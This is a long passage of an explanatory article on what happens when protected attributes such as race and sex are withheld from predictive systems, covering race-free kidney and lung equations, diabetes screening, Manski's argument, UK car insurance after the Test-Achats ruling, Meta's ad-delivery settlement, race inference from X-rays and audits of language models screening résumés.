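Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these effects. The two models that Coots and colleagues compared had almost the same AUC, yet the approval rate for black applicants would be 3 points higher under one than under the other. Zink and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed race from a cancer model. Removing a protected attribute can therefore reduce overall accuracy by less than 1% and still cause a serious loss or gain for one group.

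The remaining disagreement is about what counts as fair. Höltgen and Oliver compare selection rates, whereas Coots and colleagues and Skeem and colleagues check whether people with the same prediction have the same actual risk. A blind model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If black applicants start with a lower approval rate, as their higher default rate suggests, the blind lending model narrows the gap by underestimating their risk. In the New York income example, however, the aware logistic regression did badly on both. It had the widest selection-rate gap of the three models, and near the threshold it overestimated men's chances and underestimated women's. An engineer would replace it with the aware trees if accurate predictions mattered most, or with the blind model if equal selection rates did.

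## Clinical equations from which race was removed

Doctors have removed race from formulas in daily use, which provides evidence that comparisons on past records can't. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. Medical students led the early campaign against the practice, and the campaign gained support after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from four kinds of equation and refused to remove it from two.

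| Equation | What doctors use it for | Race by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Diagnosing kidney disease, listing patients for transplants | Removed |
| Lung function | Diagnosing lung disease and rating its severity | Removed, with one average standard for everyone |
| Cardiovascular risk | Prescribing statins and blood pressure drugs | Removed |
| Vaginal birth after a caesarean | Advising women on how to give birth | Removed |
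| Thoracic surgery | Estimating the risk of an operation | Kept |
| Osteoporotic fracture | Deciding who needs treatment for weak bones | Kept |

The two societies that kept race argued that removing it would reduce accuracy too much and that the loss would disproportionately affect underserved patients. Specialists disagree about how fracture-risk calculators should treat race. A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research had recommended a change, and the International Osteoporosis Foundation replied in 2024 that race-specific versions support equitable care. In the United States, black women break fewer bones than white women with similar risk factors. A calculator that ignores race would therefore tend to recommend treatment for some black women who don't need it and miss some white women who do.

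The trend is still towards removing race from clinical equations, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF. Most of these equations use only a few inputs, which carry little information about a patient's race, whereas AI models can infer race from a chest X-ray.

### Kidney function

Muscles release a waste product called creatinine into the blood, and the kidneys remove it. A high level therefore suggests that the kidneys are filtering slowly. Doctors can measure the filtration rate directly by injecting a tracer and timing how fast it disappears, but a blood test and a formula are much cheaper. In 2009 a research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, published a formula that became standard in the United States. For a man with more than 0.9 mg of creatinine per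 decilitre of blood, it was

filtration rate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is black.

The result is in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* traces the history of the factor of 1.159, which raised every black patient's estimate by 15.9%. The researchers who developed the equation included the factor because black participants in their data had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants whose kidneys filtered equally fast.

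The formula put the filtration rate of a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 at 21.4 if he was black and 18.5 if he was not. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once their rate falls to about 20. A black man therefore had to wait until his kidneys got worse, while a non-black man with the same blood test result could already join the queue.

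Some hospitals deleted the factor, so that black patients received the estimate for everyone else. The collaboration instead refitted the formula to its original data on 8,254 people, leaving out race. In the resulting 2021 equation, 142 replaces 141, −1.200 replaces −1.209 and 0.9938 replaces 0.9929. It gives both men a rate of 19.7. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a task force of two American kidney organisations spent ten months weighing the alternatives and recommended that every laboratory in the country adopt the new equation immediately.

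The collaboration tested the equations on 4,050 other people, 579 of them black, whose filtration rates researchers had measured directly. In the table, a plus sign means the estimate was too high.

| Equation | Median error, black patients | Median error, other patients | Estimates within 30% of the measured rate (black, other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1%, 89.5% |
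| 2009, factor deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4%, 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2%, 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5%, 90.8% |

Refitting the creatinine equation without race lowered black patients' estimates by about 7.3 and raised other patients' by about 3.4. The mathematics of blind models predicts roughly this split, with the smaller group's estimates moving further. Black people made up 31.5% of the original data, so their estimates should account for about 68% of the total movement. The total was 10.7, and 7.3 is 68% of it. The collaboration also found that changing the share of black participants moved error from one group to the other but did not change the difference between the groups' errors.

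The typical error for black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, and most of the loss of accuracy was in estimates for other patients. Slightly more of the black patients' estimates came within 30% of the truth. This is consistent with the theorem that withholding an input can't improve the best prediction, because the theorem concerns a formula fitted to the population it is used on. The 2009 equation was accurate on average for both groups in the data that produced it, and less so in new data. Some of the discrepancy may come from differences in how the studies measured filtration. When the collaboration adjusted for these, the 2009 equation's estimates were accurate on average for black patients and too low for the others. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that creatinine equations with a race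 term tended to overestimate filtration in black people, though results varied widely between equations.

The choice matters less when doctors also measure a second blood marker, the protein cystatin C. The 2021 equation that combines it with creatinine doesn't use race, and in both groups its estimates fell within 30% of the measured rate more often than those of either equation based on creatinine alone. Doctors order cystatin C tests much less often than creatinine tests.

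To see how diagnoses would change, the collaboration applied its equations to a national health survey. Switching to the 2021 creatinine equation raised the estimated share of black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3% and lowered the share of other adults from 11.7% to 10.3%. About 600,000 more black Americans and 3 million fewer others would be classified as having the disease. A black patient may get treatment earlier, but may also miss out on a drug that doctors avoid when the kidneys are weak. Doctors may overlook the disease in other patients, or give them a drug that their kidneys can't handle.

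OPTN, the network that runs the American transplant system, has required transplant programmes to use race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new patients since 27 July 2022. Its *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that black patients who were already on the list can receive the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral equation. Only black patients are eligible for this correction, so the network had to use race to undo the effects of the earlier equations.

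HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports on a study of 181,314 transplant candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates were credited with extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The researchers linked the policy to an increase in transplants among black candidates. A specialist in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* said that other candidates did not receive fewer transplants. Donated kidneys are scarce, so giving some people priority normally makes others wait longer. Either the supply grew, or the loss was spread over too many people for the study to detect it.

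Many eligible patients received no extra time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre. By April 2024, 109 had received extra time, including one who gained 21 years. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed as proof, and nine had died.

### Lung function

Researchers can check a kidney equation against a measured filtration rate, but they have no equivalent measurement for a lung equation, because it estimates how well a patient's lungs would work if the patient were healthy.

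In spirometry, the usual test of lung function, a patient breathes out as hard as possible into a machine that records the volume of air expelled in the first second. Tall people expel more air than short people, and young adults more than old ones, so doctors compare the result with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. By convention, a result is abnormal if it is in the lowest 5% for that group.

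Racial adjustment of these values has served opposite purposes. In the 19th century Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who defended slavery, claimed that black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20%. In 1978 American safety regulators required a racial adjustment in tests of cotton workers to stop employers from turning away black applicants. The main American and European lung societies began recommending race-specific values for patients in 2005. In 2012 an international group, the Global Lung Function Initiative, published separate values for white, black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. In 2022 it replaced them with a single set, GLI-Global, which weights the four groups equally. The two societies now recommend GLI-Global for everybody.

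Black Americans have lower average lung volumes than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. If the reason is a harmless difference in build, a race-specific value correctly describes a healthy black person. If the reason is pollution, dangerous work or poverty, a race-specific value counts the damage as normal, and doctors may miss disease. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that a single value for everyone also implies an answer to this question. They calculate

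φ = (G − B) / (W − B),

where W and B are the 2012 values for a white and a black person of the same age, sex and height, and G is the GLI-Global value. Using B for black patients (φ = 0) amounts to assuming that none of the gap comes from harmful exposures. Using W for them (φ = 1) amounts to assuming that all of it does. An average of the two groups must lie somewhere in between.

Suppose W is 4.0 litres, B is 3.4 and G is 3.77, so φ is 0.62. A patient who expels 3.0 litres reaches 88% of the old value if black and 75% if white. With the new value, both reach 80%, so the black patient looks sicker than before and the white patient healthier.

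Adibi and Sadatsafavi estimated φ from a national survey of 9,878 adults, including 2,089 black and 1,042 Asian people. Using the new values amounts to assuming that harmful exposures caused 62% of the gap between black and white people and 39% of the gap between Asian and white people. Earlier research by Adibi and others had attributed only 26% and 7% of these gaps to social conditions. The 62% results from giving four groups equal weight, and the researchers don't present it as an estimate of actual harm. The earlier estimates may be too low, because a survey can't record everything a person has breathed over a lifetime.

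The choice of equal weights is open to question. GLI-Global uses the same data as the 2012 equations. Investigators, rather than participants, assigned some of the racial labels, and all the data on black people came from the United States. The developers say the weights make little difference.

Researchers have tried to choose between the two sets of values by testing how well each predicts illness and death. A 2024 study by Diao and colleagues compared them on 11 outcomes and found similar accuracy. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that such tests can mislead. They included a deliberately absurd standard that assigns everyone the same healthy value, regardless of age, sex or height. Among people with lung problems or a history of smoking, it predicted death within ten years better than the real standards did (an AUC of 0.79, against 0.64 for GLI-Global and 0.60 for the race-specific values).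 Older people exhale less air and are more likely to die, so a standard that ignores age turns the lung test into a partial measure of age.

The better evidence for the change comes from Burney and Hooper, who found in 2012 that black and white people with the same lung volume had the same risk of death. A doctor who uses a single standard for everyone can therefore interpret a score the same way for both groups, which is close to what calibration requires. With race-specific standards, a black patient and a white patient with the same score have different lung volumes and so different risks.

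Employers also use these tests, for jobs such as firefighting. Race-specific values compare applicants with healthy people of their own race, so about the same share of healthy applicants passes in each group. Under GLI-Global, more black applicants fall below the cut-off. If the groups differ in average lung volume and volume predicts health, no score can both have the same distribution in each group and correspond to the same risk in each group.

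The lung equations reverse the usual effect of blindness, because scores correlate with race only when the reference value ignores it. Comparing applicants only with their own racial group resembles the adjustment of test scores that Congress banned in 1991, yet the federal standard for cotton workers still recommends a race-specific equation. An employer could avoid both kinds of reference value by working out how much air the job requires and testing for that.

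The change can also hurt patients. A lower score may lead a surgeon to decide that a black patient is too weak for lung cancer surgery, although it may also bring the patient an earlier diagnosis, a higher disability payment or more priority for a lung transplant. Adibi and Sadatsafavi examined seven official documents in which medical societies reconsidered race in their equations, and none cited the research on algorithmic fairness that explains such conflicts.

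### Diabetes and other diseases with a screening threshold

Screening for diabetes is closer to the lender's problem, because it involves a predicted probability, a threshold and an outcome that a test can confirm. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used national survey data on about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70. It assumed that finding a case is worth 70 times the cost of a test, so screening someone whose risk is p has a net benefit of 70p − 1 test costs. Screening is then worthwhile above a risk of about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% threshold that current guidelines imply.

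A blind model that used age and body mass index (weight adjusted for height) was accurate overall but not within each group. Among Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Among white Americans with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% did. The model also underestimated risk for black and Hispanic people. With a single cut-off of 1.5%, some Asian Americans would therefore miss a test they needed, and some white Americans would get one they didn't need. Adding waist size, family history, income, insurance and other features did not solve the problem, but an aware model largely did.

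Adding race to the model changed everyone's predicted risk, but the screening recommendation stayed the same for 84% of Asian, 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of black people. For most people whose recommendation changed, screening was worth only slightly more or less than it cost. If a test costs $100, including the patient's time, failing to screen someone with a 1.6% risk loses $12. The average gain from including race was about $1.50 per person. It was $7.77 for Asian people, $1.60 for white people and only a few cents for black and Hispanic people.

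These averages include everyone whose recommendation stayed the same. Dividing the Asian average by the 16% whose recommendation changed gives a gain of about $49 per person, or half the cost of a test. That is still modest, but "close call" fits it less well than it fits the result for the whole population.

The pattern holds for other diseases. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) took three risk models that use race and averaged each model's predictions across racial groups, weighting each group by its share of the people who have the same other features. The last two columns of the table give benefits per 10,000 people, where 1 is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease or would develop it.

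| Disease and decision | Threshold | Same decision with and without race | Benefit of the blind model | Extra benefit from including race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer, preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, CT scan | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Including race would increase the benefit of the heart disease model by about 0.5%, the lung cancer model by 1% and the breast cancer model by 4%. The groups for whom the race-blind models were least accurate would gain the most: black people for heart disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer.

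The gains are small because doctors set the threshold where the benefits of acting equal the costs, so people near it gain or lose little either way. Under rationing, the threshold is higher, and people just below it lose much more by missing out. If the country could afford to screen only the riskier half of adults for diabetes, the threshold would be a risk of about 6%. Someone with that risk who was not screened would lose 3.2 times the cost of a test (70 × 0.06 − 1), and the gain to minorities from including race would be about ten times as large as before. If only people with a heart disease risk above 12% could get statins, including race would add 80 to a benefit of 533 per 10,000 black people, or 15%.

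Both studies assume that finding a disease benefits all racial groups equally, and the 2025 study also assumes that the race-aware models' predictions are correct. Coots and colleagues warn that if doctors diagnose a disease more readily in one group than in another, a race-aware model could make the errors worse. The opposite problem can arise with a model's inputs, as when doctors record fewer family histories for black patients.

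### Whether withholding race can help patients

In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, the economist Charles Manski (2022) concludes that removing race from risk assessments "would harm patients of all races". His proof applies the general theorem about withheld information to a doctor who wants the best for each patient. It assumes that the doctor has accurate risk estimates and that treating one patient doesn't affect another.

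Supporters of removal often say that race is a social category, not a biological one. Manski replies that the distinction doesn't matter for prediction. Doctors ask whether a woman's mother or sister had breast cancer, and the answer helps predict her risk even though nobody knows how much of the risk comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings. On the same grounds, he rejects Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones's 2020 demand that doctors identify a plausible causal mechanism before adjusting for race. He accepts that race might become superfluous if researchers could observe patients' DNA and environments directly.

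The diabetes results are consistent with Manski's claim about the direction of the effect. Every racial group gained from the race-aware model, but the gain was close to zero for black and Hispanic people. A loss of a few cents per person is small to call "harm".

His assumption of accurate estimates is the weaker part of the argument. The kidney factor came from African Americans, and doctors elsewhere applied it to other people they classed as black. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* tested it on 266 patients in the United Kingdom. With the factor, the median estimate was 20 too high, which made the patients' kidneys look much healthier than they were. Without it, the error fell to 7, and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate rose from 56% to 77%.

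*Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* includes a study of 494 people in which estimates made with the race factor were 13.3 too high on average, and leaving the factor out reduced the error to zero. But in another study in the review, estimates for people without HIV were 5.1 too high with the factor and 8.2 too low without it. "Black" covers populations that differ from one another, so a factor that suits one may be badly wrong for another. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that a European research group tested its own race-free equation on black people from France, Ivory Coast and Congo. Manski could answer that these results call for better estimates, perhaps one for each country, rather than for removing race. This is possible in principle, but researchers would need measured filtration rates from each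 population.

Doctors also have to decide which racial category a patient belongs to. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internal medicine doctor describes using a heart disease calculator at the end of a visit and having to enter the patient's race as "Black, White, or other". The doctor had to ask or guess. People of mixed ancestry have no correct answer, and the calculator's recommendation may depend on which one the doctor picks.

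A further objection is that a racial adjustment can hide the harm behind a racial gap. If dirty air caused the gap in lung function, race-specific reference values would make the damage look normal. Manski's theorem doesn't apply to this objection, because it concerns the probability of an illness, whereas a reference value defines what counts as healthy. A similar problem can arise with the calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, which used to give black and Hispanic women a lower chance of success. A doctor who sees a low number may discourage a vaginal birth or turn to surgery sooner, and later data will then appear to confirm the prediction.

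Vyas and colleagues also wrote that race-adjusted formulas may direct "more attention or resources to white patients". Manski calls this worry unfounded as long as doctors try to do the best for each patient. But transplants violate his other assumption, because a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another. Even a perfectly accurate estimate would not settle who should get a kidney first. Accuracy matters more when care is scarce, as Coots and colleagues found for rationed screening. The old kidney equation's errors tended to keep black patients waiting.

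Manski asks his opponents to explain why race should be the one useful predictor that doctors ignore, and why the social benefit of ignoring it exceeds the harm to patients. One possible benefit is that patients would trust their doctors more. Manski knew of no research on how many patients object to the use of race, but researchers have since run surveys on the question. Coots and colleagues suggest that if using race reduces trust in doctors, the small gain from better diabetes predictions may not be worth it. The gain is $1.50 per person, so a small number of patients avoiding the clinic would cancel it.

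## Systems in use that are not given the attribute

The kidney and diabetes formulas have few inputs that could stand in for race. An insurer, an advertising platform or a language model receives far more information about each person, so withholding one attribute leaves many proxies. Audits of these systems can separately establish that the attribute is recoverable from the inputs, that the system uses it, and that this use changes decisions about people. A model can carry information about sex without using it, or use it without moving anyone across a decision threshold. Decisions can also differ between groups because a feature is predictive in its own right, even if the model makes no use of what that feature reveals about the group.

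### Car insurance after the ban

Before the Test-Achats ruling ended insurance pricing by sex in December 2012, the consultancy Oxera forecast that young women's car insurance premiums would rise by up to 25% on average. One month after the ban, the British comparison site Uswitch reported increases of up to 50% for women aged 17 and 18 and a fall of 5% for men of the same age, according to Insurance Post's *Youngest female motorists hit with 50% premium rise, claims report*. An index by the AA, a British motoring organisation, showed premiums up about 12% for women aged 17 to 22 and roughly level for men of that age.

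The AA's figures appear in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, which includes a commentary by the rating agency Fitch. Fitch also notes that premiums for this age group had roughly doubled since January 2010, as insurers tried to recover the rising cost of injury claims and fraud. Because prices were changing so much for other reasons, simply comparing premiums before and after the ban gives weak evidence of its effect. A legal commentary from Newcastle University (2016) accepts only that the ruling "may have caused some adjustments" in pricing.

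The gap between men's and women's premiums did not close. Confused.com, another comparison site, told Which? for its article *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* that men typically still pay more. The Guardian's *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (2017) reported a "four-fold rise in premiums" for men. Premiums can hardly have quadrupled in four years, and the headline suggests that the figure describes the gap between the sexes.

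A gap between men's and women's prices can remain even if insurers haven't found a substitute for sex. In the invented example of 500 women and 500 men with small and large cars, men's claims average €820 and women's €340, a difference of €480. A blind insurer charges men €724 on average and women €436, which reduces the difference to €288. If the insurer instead averages sex out and adjusts its prices to cover the claims, a difference of €192 remains, because men drive larger cars and larger cars cost more to insure. The other €96 of the blind insurer's gap comes from car size acting as a proxy for sex.

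Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2015), in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, tried to separate these parts using data from a car insurer. They compared the industry's usual response to the ban, which is to drop sex from the pricing formula, with a benchmark that removes the direct effect of sex but keeps the old weights on the other features. They concluded that the usual response would probably produce proxy effects for younger and older drivers.

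Their method can work from an insurer's old price list, without its claims records. In their simulations, fitting a formula without sex to the old prices gave the same weights as fitting it to the claims, and the estimates were more precise. This is because the old prices already summarise what sex and the other features predict about claims, without the chance variation in who has an accident. However, the result only forecasts what insurers would do if they simply deleted the sex column, and does not show what they did.

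To look for the effect in British car insurance quotes, Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared how quotes changed after the ban in occupations with different shares of women (*Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'*, 2015). Among young drivers, quotes shifted in favour of occupations held mostly by women, as they would if occupation had partly replaced sex as a pricing factor.

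Fitch defended occupation as a risk factor in its own right, citing a 2011 survey in which pilots of harbour ships, mostly men, got cheaper quotes than nurses, mostly women. Owners of mobile discos got the highest quotes, probably because they drive late at night. But insurers could still use sex in 2011, so they did not need a proxy. According to the mathematics of omitted variables, the weight on occupation would change only after the ban. McDonald and Fitch can both be right, since occupation can predict accidents independently of sex and also pick up part of the effect of sex.

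Some insurers may have broken the rules. Fabris and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, requested quotes for invented drivers and found that both sex and birthplace directly affected the price. A follow-up, *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), again compared pairs of drivers who differed in only one attribute, using both the cheapest quote and the average of the five cheapest, and found that birthplace still affected prices, to the disadvantage of drivers born abroad. Because the drivers in each pair are otherwise identical, proxies cannot explain such a difference, and this kind of test would miss an insurer that sets prices by occupation to target women.

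### Facebook's audiences

Facebook lets advertisers upload a list of people, such as past customers, and finds other users who resemble them. Fair housing groups sued the company in March 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. Under a settlement a year later, Facebook built a separate version of the tool for housing, credit and job ads. The new version, called Special Ad Audiences, did not use age, sex, relationship status, religious and political views, school or postcode. It could still use people's region, profession and online behaviour.

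Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made the audiences less skewed. They used public voter records to build lists of 10,000 people with a known make-up, gave each list to both versions of the tool, and compared the audiences. For sex and age, they ran the same neutral advertisement for Google's search engine and recorded who saw it.

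| People on the uploaded list | What the researchers measured | Original tool | Tool without the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among those who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among those who saw the ad | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| All black | Share of known black and white voters in the audience | 61.0% and 16.0% | 62.3% and 12.3% |
| All white | Share of known black and white voters in the audience | 16.9% and 42.0% | 10.4% and 35.8% |
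| All Democrats | Share of known Democrats and Republicans in the audience | 51.6% and 31.8% | 42.2% and 25.8% |
| All Republicans | Share of known Democrats and Republicans in the audience | 28.1% and 50.0% | 25.0% and 47.0% |

The results for age were similar. With either tool, a list of people aged 18 to 24 produced an audience with an average age of about 22, and a list of people over 65 produced one with an average age of 57 to 63.

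The evidence on race is weaker. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so Sapiezynski and colleagues excluded a large list of black or white voters from each audience and noted how far Facebook's estimate of the audience's size fell. Most people in the audiences were not on these lists, and the researchers call the result suggestive. In the test shown in the table, the skew towards black voters was stronger without the attributes, but over 20 repetitions with different lists, removing the attributes reduced the racial skew slightly.

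An all-female list is a severe test of blindness to sex. Facebook's tool looks for people who resemble those on the list, and the most obvious thing these people share is that they are women. Any feature that helps identify women therefore helps the tool find matches. A lender, by contrast, trains its model to predict repayment, which may have little to do with sex.

The researchers also tried a more realistic list, posing as Facebook looking for people like its current staff. They generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", about 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. A job ad aimed at the resulting Special Ad audience went to men 88% of the time, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 accounted for 48% of deliveries to the first audience and 15% to the second.

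Facebook removed the fields it had agreed to remove, and Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse it of breaking the settlement. The other information about its users was enough to reproduce most of the skew.

A different part of Facebook's system then decides which members of an audience see an ad, and making the audience tool blind has no effect on this step. When the researchers sent several job ads to the same roughly balanced audience, 72% of the people who saw an ad for supermarket work were women, and 66% of those who saw an ad for work in artificial intelligence were men.

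### From a rule about inputs to a target for results

The US government sued as well, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled in June 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the government considered the Special Ad Audience tool itself discriminatory, though it did not use sex as an input. Part of the case rested on disparate impact, a theory the federal government has since retreated from. According to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also had to build a system to measure and correct skew in who sees each housing ad.

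The Variance Reduction System compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to people who fit the advertiser's criteria. The other is each group's share of the showings of this particular ad. The variance, as the settlement uses the word, is

½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

summed over the groups. If men make up half of the eligible total but receive 40% of an ad's showings, the variance is 10%. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes with the BISG formula that lenders use.

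To reduce the variance, the system changes the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf in the auction for each user's attention. The program that raises or lowers the bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's variance, but not the user's race or sex. The system therefore resembles the weakest version of the blind rule, and relies on proxies to shift the ad towards the group that has seen too little of it.

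By the end of 2023, Meta had to bring the variance to at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81% by estimated race, counting ads shown at least 1,000 times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported that an outside reviewer had found the company in compliance, and announced plans to extend the system to job and credit ads. The settlement put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

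In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, declaring one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. Without the system, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. In the other 18 pairs, which tested sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 without the system, so there was less to correct. They could not see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the average delivery of ads with the system switched on. This makes the system look somewhat more effective than it is, but the drop in racial variance is too large for that to explain all of it.

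The system had a much smaller effect on job and credit ads, where Meta had extended it voluntarily and had no legally binding target. An ad for a hair product went to black users 60% to 65% of the time without the system, 43% to 44% of the time when the researchers declared it a housing ad, and 55% to 60% of the time when they declared it a job or credit ad.

With the system switched on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons with the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, and equality of this kind is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants equal access to housing ads.

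Imana and colleagues also found loopholes in the settlement's targets. An ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced, because the targets are based on showings rather than people. Large and small ads also have equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so a platform could meet the target for race by correcting only the smaller ads, which make up about a fifth of what people see. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this.

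Splitting an ad's budget between demographic groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. This result fits the proof by Lipton and colleagues in favour of using the attribute openly.

### Race in medical images

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, although radiologists do not see it there. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays. Obvious explanations such as body mass index and breast density did not account for this, since on their own they predicted race with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61. The networks could still predict race when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

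An imaging model can therefore still infer race after a hospital deletes the race field from its records. But Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their results do not show whether a network trained to detect pneumonia also uses it.

To test whether a diagnostic network uses race, researchers often freeze it and train a small program to predict race from its internal numbers. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed that success in this test is not enough, because a network can carry details of an image through its calculations without giving them any weight in the diagnosis. The paper also reported that error rates differed between racial groups, but that part of the difference disappeared after correcting for differences in the groups' make-up and rates of disease.

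In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came to the less reassuring conclusion that diagnostic models do use demographic information as a shortcut. For example, a model may treat signs of age as evidence of a disease that is more common in old people. The study used six collections of chest X-rays, along with images of skin and eyes. Training methods that suppress the shortcut closed the gaps in error rates on data like those used in training, but the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at those other hospitals.

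Some of the signal may come from the equipment rather than the body. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that the way hospitals take and process images affects the predicted race, and that accounting for this narrowed the gap in missed diagnoses. All of these studies used stored images, so they show changes in a model's output but not whether a doctor who saw it would have treated anyone differently.

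### Résumés without names

An engineer can delete the column for sex from a lender's file, but a résumé or letter has no such column. An applicant's background may show in an email address, a women's football team, a temple where the applicant volunteers or a turn of phrase. A language model has also learned from its training text which names, hobbies and places tend to appear together, so it can make these connections before an employer gives it any résumés.

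Patterns in data about people can follow an attribute that nobody supplied. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) arranged survey and census records on a map that places similar people close together, leaving out attributes such as age and income. One axis of the map still followed the missing attribute, with a correlation of up to 0.85. They prove that if an axis has a correlation of r with membership of one of two equally large groups, the groups' averages on that axis lie 2r standard deviations apart, so a correlation of 0.8 puts them 1.6 standard deviations apart. A program that relied on this axis would treat the groups very differently, but the map makes no decisions.

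Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 language models on anonymised résumés in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés for real job descriptions and made 40 versions of each, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or white men and women. The models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with scores of at least 0.911. F1 combines how many members of a group a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group, and a perfect score is 1.

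To find out which details revealed applicants' ethnicity and gender, the researchers removed them one type at a time. One model's score for ethnicity stayed at about 0.97 when only languages were left, and fell to 0.13 without them. The score for gender rose as more types of detail were added, from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

Deleting languages from a résumé may not hide ethnicity. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested the other clues alone. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested them in *Beyond the Name*, making 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés and writing "English (Professional proficiency)" on every one. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the text was explicit. With faint clues, the best model was right 69% of the time and the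 worst 8.6%.

The two audits had different results on whether this information changes decisions. In Singapore, the models compared each résumé with an otherwise identical one that lacked the added section. They could declare a tie, and the researchers swapped the order to cancel any preference for the first résumé. Averaged over the models, the most favoured group's win rate was 6.5 percentage points above the least favoured group's. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian applicants did worst. When the models scored résumés separately, Malay women ranked lowest. The ranking of the groups was fairly consistent across models.

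In Australia, the largest common difference in scores between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models recommended every applicant for the shortlist, which partly explains why there was no measurable effect, since a model that accepts everybody can't discriminate between groups. A more selective employer might see a difference.

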